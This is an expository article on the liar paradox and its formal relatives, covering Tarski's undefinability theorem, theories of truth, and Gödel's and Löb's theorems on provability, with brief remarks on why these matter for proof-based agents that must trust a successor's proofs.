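# The Liar Paradox and Its Relatives in Agents' Reasoning About Proofs

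## What is the liar paradox, and how can a theory talk about itself?

The liar paradox is a contradiction that follows, by ordinary reasoning, from a sentence that denies its own truth, such as "This sentence is not true". Philosophers have known it since antiquity, and from the 1930s on, logicians used the same construction to prove theorems. Alfred Tarski used it to show that no sufficiently rich language can define its own truth. Replacing "true" with "provable" yields the theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb on what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. Those theorems matter to any agent that acts only on what it can prove, because it may have to decide whether to trust its own proofs or those of a successor it builds.

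Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then things are as L describes them, so L is not true. If L is not true, then, since this is what L expresses, L is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, and no other case is possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) treats the "false" and "not true" versions separately, because "This sentence is false" might avoid paradox by being neither true nor false. L cannot avoid it this way, since a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which is all L claims. Giving up the assumption that L must be either true or not true does not help much either. The first half of the argument shows, without that assumption, that supposing L is true leads to a contradiction, so L is not true. But that is what L says, so L is true.

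Self-reference alone does not cause a paradox. "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is about itself and is false, since it contains five. Paradoxes like the liar come from combining self-reference with truth, in particular with the principle that we may always infer from a sentence that it is true, and infer the sentence from the claim that it is true.

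Tradition credits the paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the Megarian school in the 4th century BC. In an older story, Epimenides the Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, called that version untidy because the contradiction disappears if Epimenides was a liar who occasionally told the truth, or if some other Cretans were honest. St Paul repeats the remark in his letter to Titus, apparently without noticing the paradox. Medieval logicians studied such sentences at length under the name *insolubilia*, and in the 14th century John Buridan discussed a version in which two sentences refer to each other.

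### Doing without the word "this"

The phrase "this sentence" is an obvious possible source of the paradox. Quine considers the objection that the phrase, used this way, refers to nothing. Replacing it with the sentence it is supposed to stand for gives "'This sentence is false' is false". The outer sentence is now about the inner one, not itself, so no contradiction follows. If the objection were right, we could remove the paradox by banning the phrase.

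Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not be enough to prevent the paradox. Suppose Max claims that what Agnes says is true, while Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. Neither claim refers to itself, yet Max's is true if and only if Agnes's is, and hers is true if and only if his is not. A paradox can even arise by accident, as when someone in room 101 writes on the blackboard, "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true," without realising which room they are in.

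Quine's own construction needs neither a second speaker nor an accident. It rests on an operation that we can perform on any phrase: write the phrase down, and put in front of it the same phrase in quotation marks. Performed on "has three words", the operation gives

"has three words" has three words

which is true. Now perform it on the phrase "yields an untruth when put after its own quotation". (Quine's wording has "falsehood"; "untruth" gives the stronger liar.) The result is

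"yields an untruth when put after its own quotation" yields an untruth when put after its own quotation.

The subject of this sentence is a string of nine words. The sentence says that performing the operation on that string produces something untrue. But the operation produces the displayed sentence itself, so the sentence is true if and only if it is not. It refers to itself by giving instructions that produce the same sentence when followed, without using "this" or a name for itself.

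Quine contrasts the liar paradox with the barber who shaves all and only those men in his village who do not shave themselves. Such a barber would shave himself if and only if he did not, so the sensible conclusion is that no village has one. We can't say the same of the liar sentence, because it is plainly there on the page, so the problem must lie in our principles about truth.

The rules of English are not all explicit, so someone could still suspect a trick in the quotation marks. It therefore helps to repeat the recipe in a language where every rule is explicit.

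### Theories and proofs

The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables that range over the natural numbers, and the usual logical vocabulary (¬ for "not", → for "if ... then", ∀ for "every", ∃ for "some"). The number 2 has the name SS0. A formal theory T consists of axioms in such a language. A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Checking a proof must be a mechanical task that a computer, or a clerk who knows nothing about numbers, could do. "T proves φ", in symbols T ⊢ φ, means only that a proof ending in φ exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

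Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of this kind. Its axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Writing Sy for the successor of y, they define addition by x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), and multiplication by x × 0 = 0 and x × Sy = (x × y) + x. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is still routine.

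A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and PA is consistent exactly if it does not prove 0 = 1. A theory T proves a sentence if and only if adding the negation of that sentence to T produces an inconsistent theory (Heck 2022, *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*). We will use this elementary fact often below. If T proves the sentence, adding its negation immediately gives a contradiction, and the converse is proof by contradiction.

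### Sentences as numbers

PA's sentences are about numbers, but the liar needs a sentence about sentences, so Gödel assigned each sentence a number. Heck compares this with the way a word processor handles text, and gives a coding simple enough to use by hand. The language needs fifteen basic symbols, and base-16 notation has fifteen digits besides zero, so each symbol gets its own digit. For example, 0 becomes b, = becomes f, and ¬ becomes 8. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which is 3,067 in ordinary notation. Since no symbol uses the digit zero, zero can serve as a comma, so a list of formulas, such as a proof, can also be coded as a single number. The details of the coding matter little as long as translation in both directions is mechanical. The code number of φ is usually written ⌜φ⌝.

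Operations on sentences now become operations on numbers. Putting ¬ in front of 0 = 0 gives 8bfb, so negation takes 3,067 to 35,835. Checking a proof becomes a calculation too, and PA can carry out any calculation on particular numbers (Heck notes that Q, a much weaker theory without induction, is enough). So there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) such that PA proves Prf(n, m) if the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) if it does not.

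The provability predicate applied to φ is the formula ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), which means that some number codes a proof of φ. The standard abbreviation is □φ, or □_T φ when it matters which theory T the proofs belong to.

If φ has a proof, some number n codes that proof. PA can prove that n does so, and therefore proves □φ. But if φ has no proof, PA may not prove ¬□φ. PA can prove, for each number n separately, that n does not code a proof of φ, but these infinitely many theorems do not together form a proof that no number does.

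Nearly everything else that anyone needs to know about □ fits into three derivability conditions, which Löb put into their now standard form in 1955. In the numbering that Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, use, they are:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that anyone with a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can combine them into a proof of ψ.
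- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

D1 is the easy half of the asymmetry above. D3 comes from carrying out the argument for D1 inside T itself. This is the laborious part, because one has to define formulas, codes and proofs in terms of addition and multiplication, and then prove their properties from the axioms. Saitou and Noguchi have now done this in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. They know of no earlier machine-checked version that stays entirely within arithmetic.

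The list omits two principles that resemble D1. One is φ → □φ, "if φ, then φ is provable". D1 is weaker because it applies only to sentences that T has proved. The other is □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". All sentences of this form make up the soundness schema, which expresses within T that T's proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove every instance of the schema.

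### Consistent and yet wrong

A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Logicians also use "sound" in a different sense, for inference rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood.) A sound theory must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. However, a consistent theory can still prove false sentences, so it may not be sound.

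The arithmetical sentence ¬□(0 = 1), written Con(PA), states that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. We assume that it is, as almost everyone does, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers. Adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent, to PA gives a theory we call PA*. PA* is consistent, because if it were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA) by the elementary fact above. PA* is also unsound, because its new axiom is false. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA*, and PA* proves this, so PA* also proves the false statement that PA* is inconsistent.

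PA* proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. A theory is called ω-inconsistent when it proves that some number has a property while refuting the claim for every number one can name. This is a serious defect but not a strict contradiction. PA* avoids contradiction because each proof has finitely many lines, so it can rule out the first million candidates but never all of them.

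A theorem that Gödel proved in 1929 implies that every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. PA* is consistent, so it has a model. Something in that model satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", and it cannot be an ordinary number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that such a structure, called a nonstandard model, must contain extra, "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers.

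Heck builds a nonstandard model of the weak theory Q by adding Augustus Caesar to the natural numbers. Caesar is his own successor, and any sum that involves him equals Caesar. With a suitable rule for multiplication, all the axioms of Q hold, so Q cannot prove that no number is its own successor. PA can prove this by induction, so no model of PA contains an element like Caesar. But induction does not rule out every extra element. In a model of PA*, each extra element has a successor different from itself, so there are infinitely many of them. One of them satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not code any finite list of formulas that anyone could write down.

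So even a consistent theory can prove that a proof exists when there is none. For example, PA* ⊢ □_PA(0 = 1), but PA has no proof of 0 = 1. A theory avoids this error if it is 1-consistent, a modest form of soundness which means that it proves no false claim of the form "there is a number that passes this mechanical test". PA is 1-consistent if it is sound, but PA* is not 1-consistent.

### The diagonal lemma

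The last tool is Quine's recipe in arithmetical form. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is provably equivalent to the claim that D's own code number has property A. This holds for PA and for much weaker theories.

The proof, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, uses nothing beyond substitution. If n is the code of a formula with a free variable x, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for n in place of x in that very formula. This is a mechanical operation, so PA can calculate it. Then:

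1. Given A(x), let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x)).
2. B(x) has a code number. Call it k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), that is, A(sub(k)).
4. By definition, sub(k) is the code of what we get by putting k for x in the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), and the result is B(k), which is D. So sub(k) = ⌜D⌝, and PA proves this equation by calculation.
5. D is A(sub(k)), and sub(k) equals ⌜D⌝. So PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

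This proof takes one shortcut by using the symbol "sub", which the language of arithmetic lacks. The full proof uses a formula S(x, y, z) that expresses the substitution, and takes B(x) to be ∃y(A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)), "the result of the substitution has the property A". The rest of the proof is the same, but the formulas become very long. According to Heck, the logician George Boolos once had a graduate student write out a formula for an operation of this kind in basic symbols, and it ran to about six pages.

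The proof is much less mysterious when compared with Quine's sentence. The formula B(x) corresponds to the nine-word phrase, the numeral k to the phrase's quotation, and putting k into the formula to putting the phrase after its own quotation. In both cases, the finished sentence describes the result of an operation on one of its parts, and that result is the sentence itself.

The lemma gives a provable equivalence between D and the statement that D has the property A. The two sides therefore have the same truth value, but the lemma does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. Logicians do describe the lemma as "D says of itself that it has the property A", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this too literally. The equivalence is enough for the theorems built on the lemma, and the old worry about whether "this sentence" really refers to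 anything does not apply to it.

The lemma requires A(x) to be a formula of the language. The construction of □ gives us such a formula for "x is not provable", and the resulting D is the sentence Gödel used. If arithmetic also had a formula for "x is not true", the lemma would produce the liar itself, as a sentence about whole numbers.

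## Why can no language define its own truth?

Suppose someone offers us an arithmetical formula True(x) that is supposed to hold of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. The least we can ask of it is the T-schema, that is, True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. "2 + 2 = 4" should count as true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4, and so on for every other sentence, however complicated. Tarski's undefinability theorem states that no consistent theory T to which the diagonal lemma applies can prove all these equivalences, whichever formula we pick for True(x). The proof takes four lines:

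1. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x). This gives a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
2. The T-schema for L gives T ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
3. Together these give T ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
4. A sentence equivalent to its own negation is a contradiction, so T is inconsistent.

The theorem limits what arithmetic can express as well as what it can prove. The equivalence in line 1 is a theorem of PA and therefore true. If True(x) held of exactly the true sentences, line 2 would also be true, and then so would line 3, which is impossible. Arithmetic can define provability in PA but not truth, so the two must differ. If PA is sound, some truths therefore have no proof in it. Gödel had found the undefinability result by 1931 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann, but he never published it, and the theorem is named after Tarski.

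Arithmetic can still define truth for part of its own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that one formula defines truth for all sentences without quantifiers, and that for any fixed limit on quantifier complexity, another defines it for all sentences within that limit. The liar sentence for each formula falls just outside the formula's range.

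### What the proof assumes

The full T-schema is still inconsistent with PA if we add "true" to the language as a new basic symbol instead of defining it, because the diagonal lemma also applies to the enlarged language. Splitting the schema in two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, helps show what else could be given up. "Capture" is the step from φ to True(⌜φ⌝), and "release" is the step back.

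The liar argument depends on four principles. The law of excluded middle gives it two cases, one where L is true and one where L is not true. Release produces a contradiction in the first case, and capture produces one in the second. Explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, then makes every sentence provable.

Each of the main responses gives up something different:

- Tarski gives up the assumption that a language can apply "true" to all its own sentences.
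- Saul Kripke's construction, in its best-known reading, gives up excluded middle.
- Graham Priest gives up explosion and accepts the contradiction.
- Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap give up the idea that "true" picks out one fixed set of sentences.
- Most axiomatic theories in classical logic give up capture and release as general laws and keep weaker versions.

Some logicians instead restrict how we may combine inferences. Each case of the argument uses its assumption twice, once to derive the opposite and once to form the contradiction. A "noncontractive" logic does not let us use a single assumption twice in this way. A "nontransitive" logic does not always let us chain together steps that are each valid on their own.

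### A ladder of languages

Tarski's own solution separates the language we talk about from the language we talk in. The object language L₀ has no truth predicate. The metalanguage L₁ contains L₀ and adds a predicate True₀, which applies only to sentences of L₀. All instances of the T-schema for sentences of L₀ then hold without contradiction.

We can still build a liar in L₁, a sentence D equivalent to "D is not true₀". But D belongs to L₁, and True₀ applies only to sentences of L₀, so D is not true₀. D is equivalent to that statement, so D is true in the sense of "true" that belongs to L₂, the next language up. Nothing in L₁ lets us infer from this that D is true₀, so there is no contradiction.

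The hierarchy requires an endless series of truth predicates. Even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two, one from L₁ and one from L₂. Combining the levels into a single predicate, "true at some level", would bring the paradox back, so a defender of the hierarchy has to explain why we can't have that predicate.

Kripke added an objection from ordinary conversation. Suppose Jc says that everything Michael says is true, while Michael says, among other things, that everything Jc says is true. Each remark must then be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. People often say such things, usually without paradox, and don't know which level they are speaking on.

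The hierarchy helps us trust proofs because a theory higher up can prove that everything a lower one proves is true. For example, we can add to PA a truth predicate for the sentences of arithmetic only, with axioms that follow Tarski's definition, such as that a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are. If we also let the induction axioms mention the new predicate, the enlarged theory can prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth. It can then prove, by induction on the length of a proof, that everything PA proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it follows that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. The extended induction axioms are essential, since the truth axioms without them yield no new theorems of pure arithmetic.

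A reasoner can prove that arithmetic is sound if it moves to a stronger theory, but that proof does not show that the stronger theory is sound.

### Kripke's construction

In 1975 Kripke showed how a language could contain a truth predicate for all its own sentences if some of them lack a truth value. He starts with two empty lists, the extension for sentences that count as true and the anti-extension for sentences that count as false. At each stage, he uses the current lists to work out which sentences are true or false, then uses the results to make the lists for the next stage.

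Sentences get their values by the rules of Strong Kleene logic. "φ is true" is true if φ is in the extension, false if φ is in the anti-extension, and otherwise has no value. Negation swaps true and false, and the negation of a sentence with no value also has no value. "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value, and false only if both parts are false.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
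|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true | true |
| "2 + 2 = 4" is true | none | true | true | true |
| "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" is true | none | none | true | true |
| The liar | none | none | none | none |

At stage 0, arithmetic alone settles "2 + 2 = 4". The second sentence has no value yet, because its subject is not on either list. At stage 1 "2 + 2 = 4" is in the extension, so the second sentence becomes true, and the third becomes true one stage later. Some sentences don't get a value at any finite stage. "Every sentence in this series is true" gets its value only once the whole infinite series is in the extension, so Kripke continues the process into transfinite stages.

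Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value, because adding to the lists cannot undo a value the rules have already assigned. The language has a fixed set of sentences, so eventually a stage adds nothing new. At this "fixed point", φ and "φ is true" are either both true, both false or both without a value.

The liar sentence L never gets a value. L is equivalent to "L is not true", so it can come out true and enter the extension only if it is already in the anti-extension. Likewise, it can enter the anti-extension only if it is already in the extension. So there is no first stage at which L could enter either one.

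"This sentence is true", often called the truth-teller, gets no value either, but it could consistently be given one. If we put it in the extension or the anti-extension at the start, it would stay there. Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Notes to Liar Paradox* that different starting lists lead to different fixed points, and that Kripke's term "grounded" covers only the sentences settled in the smallest one.

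Kripke's language escapes Tarski's theorem because its logic is not classical. "L or not L" has no value, so excluded middle fails. The version of the liar argument that avoids excluded middle also fails, because deriving a contradiction from L no longer proves "not L" when L might have no value. But the T-schema does not fully hold, since "L is true if and only if L" has no value when neither side has one. Strong Kleene logic has no logical truths, not even "if φ, then φ". Hartry Field and others have worked on adding a better "if" to it.

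### The strengthened liar

Let S be the sentence "S is not true, or lacks a value". If S is true, then neither half of it holds, so S is not true. If S is false, its first half holds, so S is true. If S lacks a value, its second half holds, so S is true. Adding a status besides true, false and valueless would not help, since we could write that status into the sentence too.

Kripke's language avoids S only because it cannot express "lacks a value", so it also cannot express that the ordinary liar, L, lacks one. "L is not true" is equivalent to L and so has no value. "L is neither true nor false" is equivalent in this logic to "L is both true and false", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, and a believer in gaps does not want to assert that. From outside the construction, we can see that L is in neither list, but we do so in a richer metalanguage, of the kind Kripke's construction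 was meant to make unnecessary. Kripke acknowledged that the language cannot express some semantic concepts.

Several philosophers, including Vann McGee and Scott Soames, reply in effect that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that the word "true" was never meant to express. Another reply distinguishes rejecting a sentence from accepting its negation, so that someone can reject both L and "not L" without contradiction. But rejection is an attitude, and we cannot put an attitude inside a longer sentence, such as one beginning "If L is not true, then ...". Field instead adds an operator "determinately", which lets us assert that L is not determinately true. We then need "determinately determinately" to describe "This sentence is not determinately true", and Field supplies an infinite series of such operators, each stronger than the last. This series looks much like Tarski's hierarchy,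 although "true" remains a single predicate.

Contextualists, among them Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge, hold that the context changes during the liar argument. On Burge's account, "true" has a hidden parameter that the context sets. The liar sentence is not true in the sense we start with, and when we conclude that it is therefore true, we are using a wider sense. The paradox returns with sentences about "all contexts", so contextualists have to restrict such generalisations or explain them otherwise.

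Returning to classical logic does not remove S either. We can "close off" Kripke's construction by counting every sentence outside the extension as not true, whether it was false or had no value. Capture and release then hold only for sentences that had a value. Let H(x), "x is well behaved", stand for any such condition, and suppose a classical theory proves H(⌜φ⌝) → (True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ) for every φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C equivalent to "C is not true, or is not well behaved", which is the strengthened liar again.

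1. Suppose C is well behaved. Then C is true if and only if C.
2. On the same supposition, the second half of C fails, so C amounts to "C is not true". This contradicts step 1.
3. So C is not well behaved. Its second half therefore holds, and hence so does C.

The theory thus proves C and also proves that C is not well behaved. William Reinhardt and, more recently, Andrew Bacon drew attention to this result. It rules out the seemingly modest principle that whatever the theory has proved is well behaved, though it is not a contradiction. A reasoner with such a theory asserts at least one sentence while also holding that "true" does not work properly for it. Some philosophers consider this a new paradox, and others consider it a correct description of the liar.

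### Accepting the contradiction

Priest instead accepts the liar argument up to the contradiction and holds that the liar is both true and not true. He rejects only the last step, which infers every other sentence from the contradiction. Priest and Richard Routley gave the name dialetheism to the view that some contradictions are true. Beall and colleagues note that LP, the logic Priest uses for this view, goes back to F. G. Asenjo in 1966.

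The construction mirrors Kripke's. The extension and anti-extension may overlap, but together they must cover every sentence. An inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. If L is both true and false, then L and "not L" are both at least true, while 1 = 0 is only false, so explosion is not valid.

In classical logic, "if φ, then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". With this reading, LP invalidates modus ponens, the inference from φ and "if φ, then ψ" to ψ, as well as explosion. For example, L and "not L, or 1 = 0" are both true in LP, the second because "not L" is true, but 1 = 0 does not follow. A dialetheist who wants to keep modus ponens needs a different "if", and then has to face Curry's paradox. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose K is true. Then K holds, so if K is true, 1 = 0, and therefore 1 = 0. This shows,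 without any supposition, that if K is true, then 1 = 0. But that is K itself, so K is true, and 1 = 0. The argument uses no negation, and accepting that some sentences are both true and false does not stop it. The new "if" has to be weak enough to block one of these steps.

Dialetheists can at least state their view of the liar in their own language, which supporters of Kripke's theory cannot do. Critics reply that dialetheists have trouble stating that an ordinary sentence is true *and not also false*, since for them "not false" doesn't exclude "false". Philosophers still dispute whether this is a real problem.

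### A value that never settles

Gupta and Belnap keep classical logic and treat the instances of the T-schema as partial definitions of "true", as Tarski had suggested. The definition is circular, because working out which sentences are true requires already knowing which are true. They therefore use it as a rule for correcting guesses. They start with any set of sentences as a guess at what "true" applies to, work out classically which sentences hold on that guess, and take those sentences as the next guess.

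If the first guess is the empty set, nothing counts as true. The liar sentence L is therefore not true, so L holds. The second guess then includes L, which makes L false. The third leaves it out, and L holds again. "2 + 2 = 4" holds at every step, while "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" is false on the first guess and true from then on. The truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it. The theory uses these patterns to classify sentences as stably true, stably false or unstable.

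The revision theory accurately describes how it feels to think about the liar, alternating between calling it true and calling it false, but it does not give us a set of true sentences. According to Gupta and Belnap, no such set exists, because truth is a circular concept that comes with a rule of revision instead of a fixed extension. This is a large concession for anyone who hoped to use "true" to certify a reasoner's output.

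### Truth by axiom

All these constructions describe a truth predicate from outside, usually using set theory. The alternative is to add "true" to PA as a basic symbol and write axioms for it. In 1992 McGee showed that it is not enough to keep the T-schema and drop only the instances that cause a contradiction. For any arithmetical sentence φ, there is a sentence D equivalent to "D is true if and only if φ". The T-schema's instance for D, "D is true if and only if D", looks innocent, but it proves φ. If D is true, then D holds, and therefore so does φ. If D is not true, then D fails, so "D is true" and φ have different truth values, and φ holds again.

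If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, adding the instance will not produce a contradiction, whether φ is true or false. There are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances, and many of them prove falsehoods about numbers.

Other axioms start from the way truth behaves in compound sentences. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard examined twelve plausible principles of truth in 1987. The twelve are inconsistent when taken together, which Scharp (2020), in *Conceptual engineering for truth*, takes as evidence that our concept of truth is itself defective. The system that logicians now call FS, after Friedman and Sheard, keeps the classical principles for every sentence of the language, including those that contain "true". A negation is true if and only if the negated sentence is not; a conjunction is true if and only if both parts are; "every number has property P" is true if and only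 if every instance is. It then adds two rules:

- If FS proves φ, it may conclude True(⌜φ⌝).
- If FS proves True(⌜φ⌝), it may conclude φ.

These rules are capture and release restricted to theorems. The first is the counterpart of condition D1 for provability. Nobody has proved L or its negation, so the rules do not apply to L. But FS cannot also have the axiom that "φ is true" is true if and only if φ is true. L is true if and only if "L is not true" is true. By the negation principle, this holds if and only if "L is true" is not true. With the axiom, it would then hold if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction.

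The main rival, the Kripke–Feferman theory KF, keeps that axiom and instead drops the principle for negation, following the way Kripke builds his extension. KF proves that the liar and its negation are either both true or both not true, without deciding which. It is also much stronger than FS, measured by how many levels of Tarski's hierarchy each can reproduce. But KF uses classical logic to describe a truth predicate that does not obey classical logic, so adding the first of the FS rules makes KF inconsistent. FS therefore looks like the better choice for a reasoner that wants to call its own theorems true.

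### McGee's sentence

The trouble with FS is that it is ω-inconsistent. This follows from a theorem of McGee (1985), in *How Truthlike Can a Predicate Be?*, that covers a broad family of theories. McGee's sentence is a liar spread over infinitely many steps. Given a sentence M, let M₀ be M itself, M₁ the sentence "M₀ is true", M₂ the sentence "M₁ is true", and so on. By the diagonal lemma we can choose M so that it is provably equivalent to "Not every Mₙ is true". Leaving out some bookkeeping about numerals, the proof in FS runs as follows:

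1. Suppose M fails. Then every Mₙ is true. In particular M₀ is true, which is to say that M is.
2. M₁, M₂, M₃ and the rest are true as well. These are the sentences "M₀ is true", "M₁ is true", "M₂ is true" and so on, so every instance of "Mₙ is true" is true. By the principle for "every", the general sentence "Every Mₙ is true" is then true.
3. That general sentence is provably equivalent to "not M", so "not M" is true. By the principle for negation, M is not true. This contradicts step 1, so FS has proved M.
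4. Since M is a theorem, the first rule yields "M₀ is true". That sentence is M₁, and it is now a theorem too, so the rule yields "M₁ is true", and so on. For each particular number n, FS proves that Mₙ is true.
5. But M, which FS proved in step 3, is equivalent to the claim that some Mₙ is not true.

Gupta and Belnap's revision process can start from the empty guess, under which nothing counts as true, so M holds. The next guess includes M₀ but not M₁, the one after that includes M₀ and M₁ but not M₂, and so on. M holds at every finite stage because each guess leaves out some sentence in the sequence, and the first one left out moves one place further along each time. Any proof in FS uses the rules only finitely often, and its conclusion holds after enough revisions, whatever the starting guess. Revision never changes the value of a purely arithmetical sentence, so everything FS proves about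 numbers alone is correct.

Each step in the proof looks reasonable on its own. The rule from φ to True(⌜φ⌝) only lets FS prove that its theorems are true, and applying it repeatedly never leads to a contradiction. The ω-inconsistency comes from combining the rule with the principle that a general claim is true if all its instances are. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, showed that the result also follows from Löb's theorem and suggested seeing it as a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

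How much this counts against FS depends on its purpose. If "true" is only a device for proving things about numbers, FS is harmless. But a theory of truth should presumably be right about which sentences are true, and FS cannot be right about all the Mₙ if n ranges over the ordinary numbers. It therefore has no standard model, as Fjellstad (2016) discusses. In a nonstandard model, the exception can occur at one of the extra elements. Second-order arithmetic can quantify over all sets of numbers, and its axioms exclude these elements. Theories of this kind have no model at all there, according to *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth*.

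## What happens when "true" becomes "provable" or "known"?

Arithmetic has no formula for "true", but it has one for "provable", so we can put "provable" into the liar sentence and see what becomes of the argument. Let T be PA, or any theory that extends PA and whose axioms a computer could recognise. Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable in T" gives Gödel's sentence G:

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

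Suppose T proves G. By condition D1, T then proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, which is equivalent to G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This makes ¬□G true, and hence also G.

In the liar argument, once we have shown that L is not true, we infer L, and from L that L is true after all, which is a contradiction. The corresponding step for G would go from G to □G, but no rule allows it. D1 covers only sentences proved in T, and we have not proved G in T, since our argument for G assumed that T is consistent. We can therefore conclude, without contradiction, that G is true but T cannot prove it.

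If T refuted G, it would prove □G, which is false if T is consistent. But some consistent theories do prove falsehoods of this kind. PA*, for example, proves that PA proves 0 = 1. To rule out a refutation of G, we therefore also assume that T is 1-consistent. T then neither proves nor refutes G, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough if we use a different sentence. A proof of φ is called a Rosser proof if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. If T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no Rosser proof".

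### From Santa Claus to Löb's theorem

Curry's paradox, named after the American logician Haskell Curry, can be used to prove anything. It troubles dialetheists because it needs no negation. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we suppose that C is true, we can infer C, and hence that Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is C itself. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists.

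To get the version for provability, take any sentence φ in place of "Santa Claus exists" and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence ψ with T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The argument no longer proves φ outright. It proves Löb's theorem:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from line 1.
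3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of the equivalence.
11. □ψ, by D1 from line 10.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

In Curry's argument, we move from "C is true" to C, but here we can't move from □ψ to ψ. We can only reason about what else is provable if ψ is, which gets us to □φ in line 7. Getting from □φ to φ requires the assumption in line 8. The T-schema supplies the corresponding step for truth for every sentence, which is why Curry's argument can prove any sentence, including "Santa Claus exists". With provability, we can take the step only for those φ for which T proves □φ → φ, and by the theorem, T already proves every such φ.

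The converse is trivial. If T proves φ, it also proves every conditional of the form "if ψ, then φ". So T proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. It doesn't prove "if G is provable, then G" for its own Gödel sentence G, although that conditional is true. The soundness schema was meant to express trust in T's proofs in general, but T proves only the instances that are redundant because it already proves φ. This is the source of the Löbian obstacle for agents that must approve successors like themselves.

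### Consistency

Let φ be 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so in T the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. This statement is equivalent to the consistency of T plus ¬φ, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

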